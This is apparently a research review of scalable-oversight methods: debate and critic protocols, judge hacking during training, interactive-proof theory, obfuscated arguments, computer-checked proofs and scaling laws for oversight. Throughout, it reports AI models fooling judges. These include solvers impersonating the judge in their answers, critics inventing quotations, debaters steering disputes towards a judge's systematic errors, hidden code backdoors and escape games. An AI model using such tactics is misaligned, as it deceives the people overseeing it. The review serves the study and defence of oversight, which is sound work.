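In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested newer models with a simpler protocol. One model proposes a solution, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The two may exchange rebuttals, and then a weaker judge decides whether the solution is right. Because the critic is free to agree, one commenter called the protocol a "scaffolded grader" instead of adversarial debate. It resembles CriticGPT more than a contest between two assigned sides. The paper mainly compared this protocol with open consultancy.

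The researchers scored judges by macro-F1. For each kind of solution, right or wrong,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 37.8 out of 100 because it would catch no wrong solutions.

The table gives macro-F1 for each pairing of debaters with a judge. The logic tasks are ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids.

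| Task and models (debaters / judge) | Solution alone | Consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Logic, Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Code, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Code, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
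| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics, gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points in three of the five code and logic pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain on code shrank to about 7 points when the researchers removed instructions that had made the judge suspicious of the proposer, because the consultancy score rose while the debate score barely changed.

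A protocol can raise macro-F1 just by making judges more willing to reject solutions, as the same commenter pointed out. Elasky and colleagues replied that, in the three successful pairings, debate also raised ordinary accuracy by 8 to 11 points and balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on right and on wrong solutions, by 13 to 14 points. Rejecting more solutions at random would not raise balanced accuracy, so the judges' verdicts had become more informative.

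Almost all of this gain came from the first critique. Full debate did no better than a single critique in the successful pairings, so an organisation that only needs a verdict could skip the rebuttals.

The mathematics results favour debate less than the comparison with consultancy suggests. Debate significantly beat consultancy for two of the three judges, but all three did worse with consultancy than with the solution alone. The gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 after a debate and 75.0 with the solution alone, so for that judge the critic only offset the harm done by the consultant's persuasion.

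### When is a critic useful?

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at classifying solutions as right or wrong, and the judge must check the critique instead of summarising it.

The arithmetic of routing between lay raters and an AI also shows how these conditions are related. Suppose that only the critic is right on a share a of all solutions, and only the judge on a share b. If the judge adopts a share s of the critic's good corrections and a share t of its bad ones, then

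judge's gain in accuracy = sa − tb

A judge that cannot tell good critiques from bad ones adopts good and bad corrections at the same rate (s = t). Its accuracy changes by s(a − b), which is positive only if the critic is more accurate than the judge. A judge that checks critiques well can gain even from a critic no more accurate than itself. For example, if a and b are both 10%, and the judge adopts 80% of the good corrections and 30% of the bad ones, its accuracy rises by five points. In principle, then, either a better critic or a careful judge could be enough to improve accuracy.

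The experiment cannot show whether meeting one condition is enough in practice, because the two unsuccessful code pairings met neither. Their critics classified solutions about as well as the judges did alone, and their judges checked less once they had a critique to read. In a sample of correct verdicts, the gpt-oss judge had worked through the problem itself in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution, but in 16% when it also saw a critique. For Qwen3-4B, the figure fell from 61% to 25%. The successful judges still did their own checking in at least 97% of cases.

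A judge may copy the critic's answer even when it appears to check it. The larger Qwen judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on hard problems, which explains part of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit came from judges accepting a more accurate critic's answers without really checking them. Each judge also came from the same model family as its critic, so the two probably shared blind spots.

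### A better judge or a critic?

On the code problems, the researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that had written the solutions and critiques. Everything the judge read stayed the same, so the macro-F1 scores form a two-by-two table.

| Judge | Solution alone | With one critique | Gain from critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 66.1 | 84.6 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 80.1 | 84.7 | 4.6 |
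| Gain from stronger judge | 14.0 | 0.1 | |

The weaker judge with a critique beat the stronger judge without one by 4.5 points. Kasparov's formula would predict this result, which held when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions. The critic and the stronger judge were largely substitutes, since either one raised the score a lot and adding the other raised it much less.

But the critique came from the stronger model, so the weaker judge was relying on that model's ability. The closest human equivalent is a novice who reads an expert's review before deciding. The protocol gave the judge access to expertise it lacked, but that expertise still had to exist, and the critic had to report it honestly. A dishonest critic could have exploited the judge's same tendency to copy to get a bad solution accepted.

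### Training against a fixed judge

Nobody had trained the models in these tests to win the judge's approval. When developers use the judge's verdicts as rewards, the model adapts to the judge and may learn to win approval without becoming more correct, which is called judge hacking.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on school-level word problems. A fixed judge rewarded each answer according to how likely it thought the answer was to be right, without seeing the correct one. There were eight judges and 12 pairings of a model with a judge. Wang measured how deeply each judge was fooled by

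h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted before training and F is the share it accepted late in training. With the smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, so h was about 0.37. Qwen2.5-1.5B went from 45% to 99%, and h was about 0.98.

Judges approved more and more answers, but the trained model's accuracy on new problems did not rise by more than four points in any pairing. Qwen2.5-7B accepted one fluent solution that had the correct numbers of pictures drawn by three people (5, 8 and 28) but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. When Wang rewarded the larger model for correct answers instead of approved ones, its accuracy rose by about five points, so the judge's errors were at least partly responsible for the lack of progress.

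Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were fooled less deeply (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The capability gap (the judge's lead over the model in training) had a weaker correlation of −0.30. Wang could not formally separate the two explanations, partly because there were only 12 pairings and partly because the measure of the gap includes the measure of the judge's quality. Size was a poor guide across model families. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, h ranged from 0.37 for Qwen to 0.85 for OLMo.

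All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they were judging, and the smaller one solved the problems about as well as the model it judged. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about judges clearly weaker than the model in training. It also had no critic, so it shows what a better judge can do but not whether a protocol could do the same.

### Training with a critic

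The research group Arcadia Alignment tested critics without training a model. To approximate training, it had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems, then favoured the ones that a weaker judge rated highest. On programming problems, this produced solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critique before the judge's verdict countered the effect. Also favouring the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

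Kenton and colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judging its solutions. In the debate version, the same Flash model also acted as a critic, which earned more reward the more often the judge rejected the solution. The judge stayed fixed and never saw the correct answers.

Without a critic, the model soon learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up.

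Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. Debate thus recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 45%

of the accuracy lost by relying on the judge. Two points is a small improvement, and avoiding the later decline matters more. A developer without correct answers cannot see when accuracy has peaked, and so does not know when to stop training.

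The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. The model hacked this judge faster. One critique helped, and letting the model reply to the critique helped more, bringing accuracy close to what the normal judge had achieved with a single critique. The extra step in the protocol made up for much of the judge's lost ability. The normal judge gained nothing from the reply, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found, that rebuttals add little for capable judges.

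The critic needed training too. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the model was no better than no critic. This seems to conflict with the Arcadia Alignment result, but choosing among 50 solutions puts much less pressure on a judge than a full training run does. A fixed critic may cope with a model's existing tricks and still miss the ones the model learns later.

### Critics that exploit the judge

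A trained critic can also hack the judge. When Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Even with a limit, critics facing the weakened judge invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

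The paper contrasts its results with those of a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems, in which the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In some of those debates, the critic first agreed with a solution, then called it wrong in its final turn, when the other side could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept improving.

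This can happen because the solver can improve as long as right answers do better than wrong ones. Suppose the judge rejects 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. Its verdicts are nearly useless for deciding which solutions to accept, but it still accepts right solutions five times as often as wrong ones. A protocol can therefore produce a better model while making the judge worse, which is a problem for a developer who plans to use the same judge to approve the model's work afterwards.

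Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic with access to the truth could use it. When they rewarded a critic for classifying solutions correctly, it learned the task fairly well. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect the judge was either too stubborn or too inconsistent. A knowledgeable critic is of limited use if its judge does not respond to good arguments.

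### How competent must the judge be?

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above some threshold of capability. The evidence for a threshold is fairly good, but it gives only a rough idea of where the threshold is. The 2024 study is the most direct test because all its judges faced the same debater. On the questions without a hidden text, Gemma 7B gained nothing and GPT-3.5 gained a little, which would put the threshold for those questions between the two. However, GPT-3.5's gain was only just statistically significant.

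The minimum ability a judge needs to benefit from a protocol also can't be a fixed level of general ability. GPT-3.5 benefited slightly in 2024, while the much newer gpt-oss-20B did not benefit on code in 2026. gpt-oss-20B scored 78.9 from the solutions alone, so it wasn't a bad judge of code, and it more likely gained nothing because its critic had little to add. Qwen3-4B is a better candidate for a judge that was too weak, but its critic had almost no advantage either. To find the minimum, researchers would have to keep one strong critic and pair it with progressively weaker judges until the gain disappeared.

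No one has measured such a minimum for people. An organisation could test its own overseers with solutions already known to be right or wrong. It would first compare the critic's classifications with the overseers' unaided ones, then add some false critiques and count how many the overseers accept. If they accept false critiques as readily as true ones, they are only passing on the critic's opinion.

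## When can a procedure replace knowledge altogether?

An overseer who cannot tell a good critique from a bad one may still reach the right verdict if the two sides narrow their dispute to something the overseer can check. Suppose the overseer can add only two numbers at a time. One AI, Alice, says that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 51,207, and another AI, Bob, says it does not.

The judge asks Alice for the sum of each half of the list. She says 25,480 and 25,727, and the judge confirms that these add up to her total. Bob says the second figure is wrong. Alice splits that half in two and gives a sum for each part, the judge adds them, and Bob again picks the one he disputes. The disputed part shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then to 256, and after ten rounds to a single entry. Alice says it is 58. The judge looks at the list, sees 51 and rules for Bob.

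If Alice's total is wrong, Bob can always win. Two correct half-sums cannot add up to a wrong total, so in every round at least one of her figures must be wrong, and he can point to it. If her total is right and she answers truthfully, she wins whichever halves he picks. The judge does ten additions and checks one number on the list, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A list of about a million numbers would take twenty rounds.

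The judge must still be able to evaluate whatever is left at the end. If the list held 1,024 treatment decisions and the dispute were about how many of them were sound, ten rounds would leave the judge with one decision. A judge without medical knowledge could evaluate it only if the AIs could break it down further into facts a layman can check.

### What the theory establishes

Theorists study such procedures as interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it has no reason to trust. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a verifier can check answers this way for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if this takes exponential time. The method requires an exact mathematical definition of the problem. As Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*,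 the theorem is false in general when some steps depend on human judgment, which people can consult but can't write down as a formula. Having two provers compete avoids this problem.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gave the basic result for debate by replacing the human judge with a simple, fast algorithm. Alone, the algorithm can settle only questions it can work out itself. If one AI proposes a solution, the algorithm can also settle questions whose solutions are easy to check. Each further exchange between two debaters widens the range of questions it can settle, and if the number of exchanges can grow with the size of the question, it can settle any question in PSPACE. One of the paper's examples is counting the prime numbers up to an enormous limit. The debaters repeatedly halve the range, as in the disputed sum, until the judge only has to test whether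 one number is prime.

The result assumes optimal play, in which each debater always finds the best available move. A much stronger debater may tell lies that the other cannot refute. The result also assumes that the judge is reliable on every small step. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and leave it to experiments to show whether people are good enough judges.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment that came close to optimal play by using a very simple game. The judge, a small neural network, had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debate version, an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the dishonest player had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the dishonest player could change its answer. With the same judge,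 this one rule therefore raised the honest player's win rate by more than 14 percentage points. However, both players could search thousands of possible continuations before each move, which is impossible in a debate about medicine or law.

### Reducing the work

In the original theory, an honest debater might need an exponential amount of computing to win, so a real AI could lose while telling the truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only slightly more computing than solving the problem takes, even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments also stays fixed, however long the argument is.

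The protocol requires Alice to write out her whole argument, step by step. Bob names one step he considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice has drafted a long contract, a person might read a few sentences of it instead of every clause. But Alice has to explain and justify everything in advance, which could be a huge amount of work.

People often disagree about whether a step is acceptable, so one version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning and leaves one out because she thinks it is clearly flawed. She must also state the probability that a person would agree, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if close to 75% of them agree with her.

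The number of ratings this takes depends on K, which measures how sensitive the final answer is to such judgments. If no rating probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. The number of ratings grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol's figures require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step, because they are set for an extremely precise estimate. A practical version could presumably use a rougher estimate.

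Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, asked how little of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob gives the location of an error. The judge reads that location, then Alice's result for the step and the two inputs it depends on. If every result is a single bit (a 0 or a 1) and the calculation has s steps, the judge reads at most

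log₂(s) + 3 bits

The judge reads 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. All but three of those bits only specify where to look, and the judge performs just one elementary operation. No protocol could require much less reading, because the judge must read at least log₂(n) bits when the answer depends on all n bits of the input. These results again assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody has shown that debates between real language models need so little reading.

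### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob won the dispute about the sum because he could add up each half himself and see which was wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happens when he can't check the parts himself. Suppose a quick test shows that a very large number is not prime, but nobody knows how to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime because it has no factors below some value X and none above it. Bob knows that one of these two claims must be false, but he would have to start factoring the number to tell which. If he guesses, Alice splits the range again, and he will almost certainly end up disputing a claim that is true.

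In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the mistake. If the argument has 1,000 steps and one hidden flaw, a judge who checks a random step will find nothing wrong 999 times out of 1,000. An honest argument of the same length would look almost identical. The opposing debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

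Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust the argument about factors because it doesn't look like an honest proof. They worried more about debates between people over physics problems, such as what happens to a ball on a string, where dishonest debaters could build false arguments that looked like honest ones. A dishonest debater chooses a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then defends that claim in the same way. After several rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

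Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Some already had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out. If a judge is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps, and all of them must hold, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. With 60 steps, that falls to 55%.

Barnes and Christiano argue that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in many more answers than they could prove to a layman step by step, which limits how far a procedure can replace an expert. An experienced physicist may trust a way of simplifying a problem because it has worked hundreds of times. To convince a novice, the physicist would have to replace that experience with a long chain of elementary claims, and might not be able to find a mistake in it.

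### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process on the claim she picked until they reach one a person can judge. Her reward is larger the further Bob's probability was from the truth in the direction she named.

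Suppose Alice's argument has ten parts, one of which is false, and neither AI can tell which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true but still says that one of them is false. If Alice picks a part and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average gain is zero, so hiding the flaw from both sides no longer helps her.

An honest Alice can win provided she can answer all the smaller questions correctly herself and her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each supporting claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, a critic would have to overturn a quarter of those studies to remove the majority, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all 60 steps of a chain, ρ is 60. Bob could then reject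 a good argument by lowering the probability of each step by less than two percentage points.

Without stability, a dishonest Alice still loses on average, but an honest Alice may lose too. The protocol therefore avoids accepting bad arguments but may reject some good ones. Mathematical proofs and computer programs often depend on every step, so they may be hard to present in a stable form. Programmers can sometimes help by supplying many overlapping tests, so that judging whether the code works doesn't depend on any single test.

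The guaranteed reward for honesty can also be very small. It is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With ρ = 4 and five levels, that is 1/4,096, while a single reward in the last round can be as large as 1. An AI might need a lot of training to detect such a weak signal.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reported the first attempt to train models with this protocol. Both players started as copies of a one-billion-parameter model and debated questions about long texts. They did not learn to argue truthfully, and drifted into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or saying nothing informative. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. But the models were so weak that the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability before training, so the result is weak evidence about capable models. Larger experiments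 have not settled the matter either. Irving says that studies since the original debate paper have been too weak in various ways to detect obfuscated arguments.

### Judges who make the same mistake every time

All of these protocols rely on the judge to get the last step right. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* distinguishes random errors, which asking the judge repeatedly can average out, from systematic errors, which persist however often the judge is asked.

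Systematic errors are especially dangerous in debate because a dishonest debater can steer the dispute towards them. Suppose the judge of the disputed sum always reads 7 as 1, and only one of the 1,024 entries contains a 7. This judge reads 99.9% of the entries correctly. But whenever Alice gives the right total, Bob can dispute whichever half contains the 7 until only that entry is left, and the judge will rule against her.

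Systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and diverse juries might reduce the danger, according to Carro and colleagues' summary of *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026). In the disputed sum, if a single judge misreads a random 1% of entries, the list will almost certainly contain an entry that Bob can exploit. If there are several judges and each independently misreads a random 1%, Bob needs an entry that a majority of them misread. The chance that the list contains one is about 26% with three judges and about 1% with five.

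Real judges will share some errors, so they will gain less than this. Carro and colleagues found that majority votes preserved the error when the judges were copies of one AI model and most held the same false belief. They also acknowledge that their debaters argued for fixed statements and could not search for the questions their judges were most likely to get wrong. Their results therefore measure ordinary performance, not the worst case that concerns Voudouris and colleagues.

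Theorists have only partly accounted for judges who make mistakes. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* models human judgment as a function that gives one fixed answer to each question, and the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate leaves consistently wrong answers as an open problem. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for mistakes by asking each user to supply two error rates: how often a check lets a false claim through, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. An organisation could estimate both from ordinary cases, but the rates might be much higher when an AI chooses the cases. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, an outline of how a developer might argue that its AI is safe, assumes, among other things, that the human input is good and that the arguments are not obfuscated.

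### Proofs that a computer checks

Irving and colleagues imagined a judge assessing a proof thousands of pages long in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. One AI says a particular lemma contains the first mistake, and the other defends the lemma. The two AIs narrow the dispute to a single inference, which the judge may be able to check by its logical form without knowing what the terms mean. Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about relying on a person to do this.

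A proof assistant such as Lean can replace the overseer's knowledge in checking every inference of a proof. Someone writes the proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from earlier ones and from a few basic axioms. No debater has to find a flaw, so hiding one in a long argument doesn't help. Rhetoric also doesn't affect the result, whereas it sometimes swayed human judges of debates.

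In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took Wiles a year to repair. His published proof was 129 pages long. Dozens of Claude agents, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, wrote the formal version in 11 days. It has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

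Nobody has to read those lines to know that the theorem is true, because Lean checked them and they rely only on its three standard axioms. Nor does an expert have to approve the intermediate definitions, provided the final statement does not use them. If the agents misdefined some advanced concept but still derived the theorem, the theorem would be true, although other mathematicians might find that part of the work useless.

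Someone still has to read the final statement. If it left out the word "positive", it would be false, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ. If it read "for some n greater than 2" instead of "for every n", Lean would accept a proof of the case n = 4, which Fermat could prove. Anthropic used another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean mathematics. Mathematicians had already written that statement, so the agents could reuse their expertise.

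The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers, and the theorem lists them all. According to EMS Magazine (2026), the original proof took up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 mathematicians.

Scientific American calls the theorem quite simple, but stating it formally requires defining every group and family of groups on the list. For much of the project's history, mathematicians could not state the full theorem because they were still discovering new groups. A formal statement can also omit part of what mathematicians meant. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a Lean user noted that an existing formal statement covered only half of the classification. It included the claim that every finite simple group is on the list, but not that every group on the list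 is simple.

That omission matters because a list that is too long makes the first half easier to prove. If a faulty definition put every finite group on the list, the first half would be trivially true, and Lean would accept the proof. A novice could confirm that Lean had reported no errors, but would probably need a group theorist to notice that the list was wrong. Experts use the same kind of knowledge to notice when an analysis addresses the wrong question.

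Formal proofs about software have the same weakness. A company might ask an AI for a program that sorts a list and a formal proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list would meet that requirement, because the company did not specify that the output must contain the same items as the input. A programmer can add the missing condition in one line. But to specify the best treatment for a patient, doctors would have to formally state everything that makes one option better than another, including what the patient would be willing to endure.

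## Where do gains from better procedures stop as models improve?

Nobody can write a formal specification for most medical decisions, so someone has to judge what an AI proposes. A better protocol can help that person, but how much depends partly on how good the AI is and how far the overseer lags behind it.

### How many errors are left to correct

An overseer who reviews finished answers can raise accuracy only by correcting wrong ones, so the gain can't exceed the AI's error rate. GPT-5-mini correctly answered 177 of the 180 short factual questions (98.3%) that Xu and colleagues left out of their routing tests, so even a perfect protocol could have corrected only three answers, a gain of 1.7 percentage points.

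The overseers' knowledge also limits the gains from better procedures. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, GPT-5-mini was wrong 80.7% of the time, but the majority vote of lay raters was right on only 12.5% of the questions, so without help the raters could have corrected the model on at most 12.5% of them.

Replacing every AI answer with the human's changes accuracy by opportunity (the share of cases where only the human is right) minus risk (the share where only the AI is right). This change is negative once the AI is more accurate than the human.

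| Questions | Raters' majority | GPT-5-mini | Change if raters replace the AI | Most that raters could correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats with a possible hidden agenda | 83.3% | 81.7% | +1.6 | 18.3% |
| Very hard academic questions | 12.5% | 19.3% | −6.8 | 12.5% |
| Possible sabotage by an agent | 42.2% | 57.8% | −15.6 | 42.2% |
| Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% | −16.6 | 1.7% |
| Web research | 69.4% | 86.7% | −17.3 | 13.3% |

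The one gain in the table amounts to a single question out of 60.

Overriding the AI only sometimes can work better, but it requires judging very accurately when to do so. The raters were right on 147 of the 180 short factual questions, and GPT-5-mini missed three. If the raters were right on all three, they were wrong on 33 that GPT-5-mini got right. To beat GPT-5-mini alone, a routing rule would then have to be more than 11 times as likely to switch to the human answer on each of those three questions as on each of the 33. If the raters were right on only one of the three, the rule would have to be more than 31 times as likely to switch on that question as on each of the 31 that only GPT-5-mini got right.

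This limit follows from simple arithmetic, but it doesn't show when checking stops being worthwhile. An AI that takes 100,000 actions a day with a 1.7% error rate makes 1,700 mistakes, and a handful of them may cause most of the damage. People also give better models harder work, which can push the error rate back up. The limit doesn't apply to training, where a judge's verdicts can make the model itself more accurate, as they did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment with a trained critic.

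### When the model is far ahead of its overseer

Even if an AI makes many errors, its overseer may be too weak to find them. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how success changes with the capability gap. They had AI models play four games in which one side, the "Houdini", tries to get past oversight and the other, the "Guard", tries to stop it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If G is the Guard's rating and H the Houdini's, then

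P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard wins half the time against an opponent with the same rating, 24% of the time when it is 200 points behind, and 9% of the time when it is 400 points behind.

Each model has separate ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini in each game. The researchers compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The table's last column gives their estimate of how often oversight would succeed if the supervised model's general rating were 400 points above the Guard's.

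| Game | What happens | Who gains more from general ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge chooses between two debaters' answers | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A model hides a flaw in a program and another inspects it | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | An AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it | Guard | 9.4% |

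Debate looks best, but a judge who guesses would win half the time, whereas a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins.

These estimates already include the benefit of nesting, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Shorter steps are easier, but every one of them has to succeed. In one of the paper's examples, the final model is 500 points ahead of the first Guard in general ability but only 300 ahead in the game. Both sides' game ratings rise by one point for each point of general ability, so a Guard would have a 200-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. If n steps divide the 500 points equally, the gap at each step is 500/n − 200, and

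P(all n steps succeed) = [1 / (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]^n

| Steps | Gap at each step | Each step succeeds | All steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

Two steps are best here, but they add only three percentage points. Nesting helps much more when the game strongly favours the Guard. With a general gap of 1,500 points and a Guard advantage of 1,000 points at equal ability, the same formula gives a 5% chance of success for one step and 93% for eight. When the Houdini has the advantage at equal ability, extra steps don't seem to help.

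Even a 93% success rate might not be good enough. Engels and colleagues point out that if organisations repeat such a process and any failure means permanent loss of control, the chance of still having control falls exponentially with the number of attempts. At 93% per attempt, it would drop below one half by the tenth.

A large capability gap doesn't always matter, though. Engels and colleagues also had models play a game in which two players take turns adding one to four to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then moves to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose, however clever the opponent. Once models found the best strategy, further ability brought no benefit. A protocol that reduced oversight to a task this simple would protect a weak overseer from a much stronger model, as a proof checker does when the theorem is stated correctly.

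### Do the games predict real oversight?

The percentages for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The models' general ratings ranged from 1103 to 1377, so no Guard faced a Houdini more than 274 points ahead. The calculation assumes that the trends continue in a straight line and that neither side reaches a point where more ability stops helping.

In Backdoor Code, the strongest Houdinis did not clearly win more than half their games against even the weakest Guards, whereas Guards were estimated to win only 10% of games at a 400-point gap. Stronger models did better because they more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape detection than those of weaker models. This source of improvement will run out once models can nearly always write a working backdoor, although future models may also learn to hide backdoors better.

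The games also leave out much of what makes oversight hard. The Houdinis deceived because they were instructed to, not because they had learned in training what worked, and no people played as Guards. Engels and colleagues tested each step of oversight separately and assumed that the steps were independent, but a model that fooled its overseer might then help the next model do the same. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four sets, and on one set the judge's general ability made little difference.

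The study is therefore reasonable evidence that some protocols work better than others as the gap grows. It is weak evidence for any particular success rate, and its models are now well behind the best. An organisation could still use its method to compare protocols, by having models of different strengths play both sides and seeing which side gains more from extra ability.

### Panels that make the same mistakes

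An organisation could instead ask several overseers to vote. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested this in *SLMJURY* with 16 small open models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Each judge made 64,824 decisions about whether another model's answer to a question in mathematics, science or general reasoning was right. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. Among the ten possible panels of three from the five best judges, the best scored 89.61%, about 39 more correct decisions than Phi-4, and the worst scored 88.82%.

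If the members of the best panel had made independent errors, their majority vote would have been right about 97% of the time. But they shared most of their mistakes, which voting can't remove. Discussion didn't help either. Three copies of Qwen3-4B criticising each other's verdicts scored 87.0%, the best result for any three-model discussion, while one copy alone scored 87.8%.

These figures come from a great many decisions but a narrow range of judges, since the five best judges belonged to only two model families. The judges could also see the correct answer, which real overseers can't. The researchers used a program to decide which verdicts were right, and any answer it misread would look like a mistake shared by all the judges. The result is good evidence against expecting much from a panel of similar models, but it doesn't rule out gains from mixed panels of people and models. In Carro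 and colleagues' debate study, three-person juries did improve on single judges.

In the same experiments, instructions stopped helping as judges improved. When judges had to answer in one word, telling Qwen3-4B to take on a role that stressed logic raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 89.7%, about level with models more than three times its size. All six roles the researchers tried helped Qwen3-4B, even one that told it to be lenient, so the particular advice was probably not the reason for the gains. None of the six helped Qwen3-14B, which scored 89.5% without them.

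### A stronger model against the same judge

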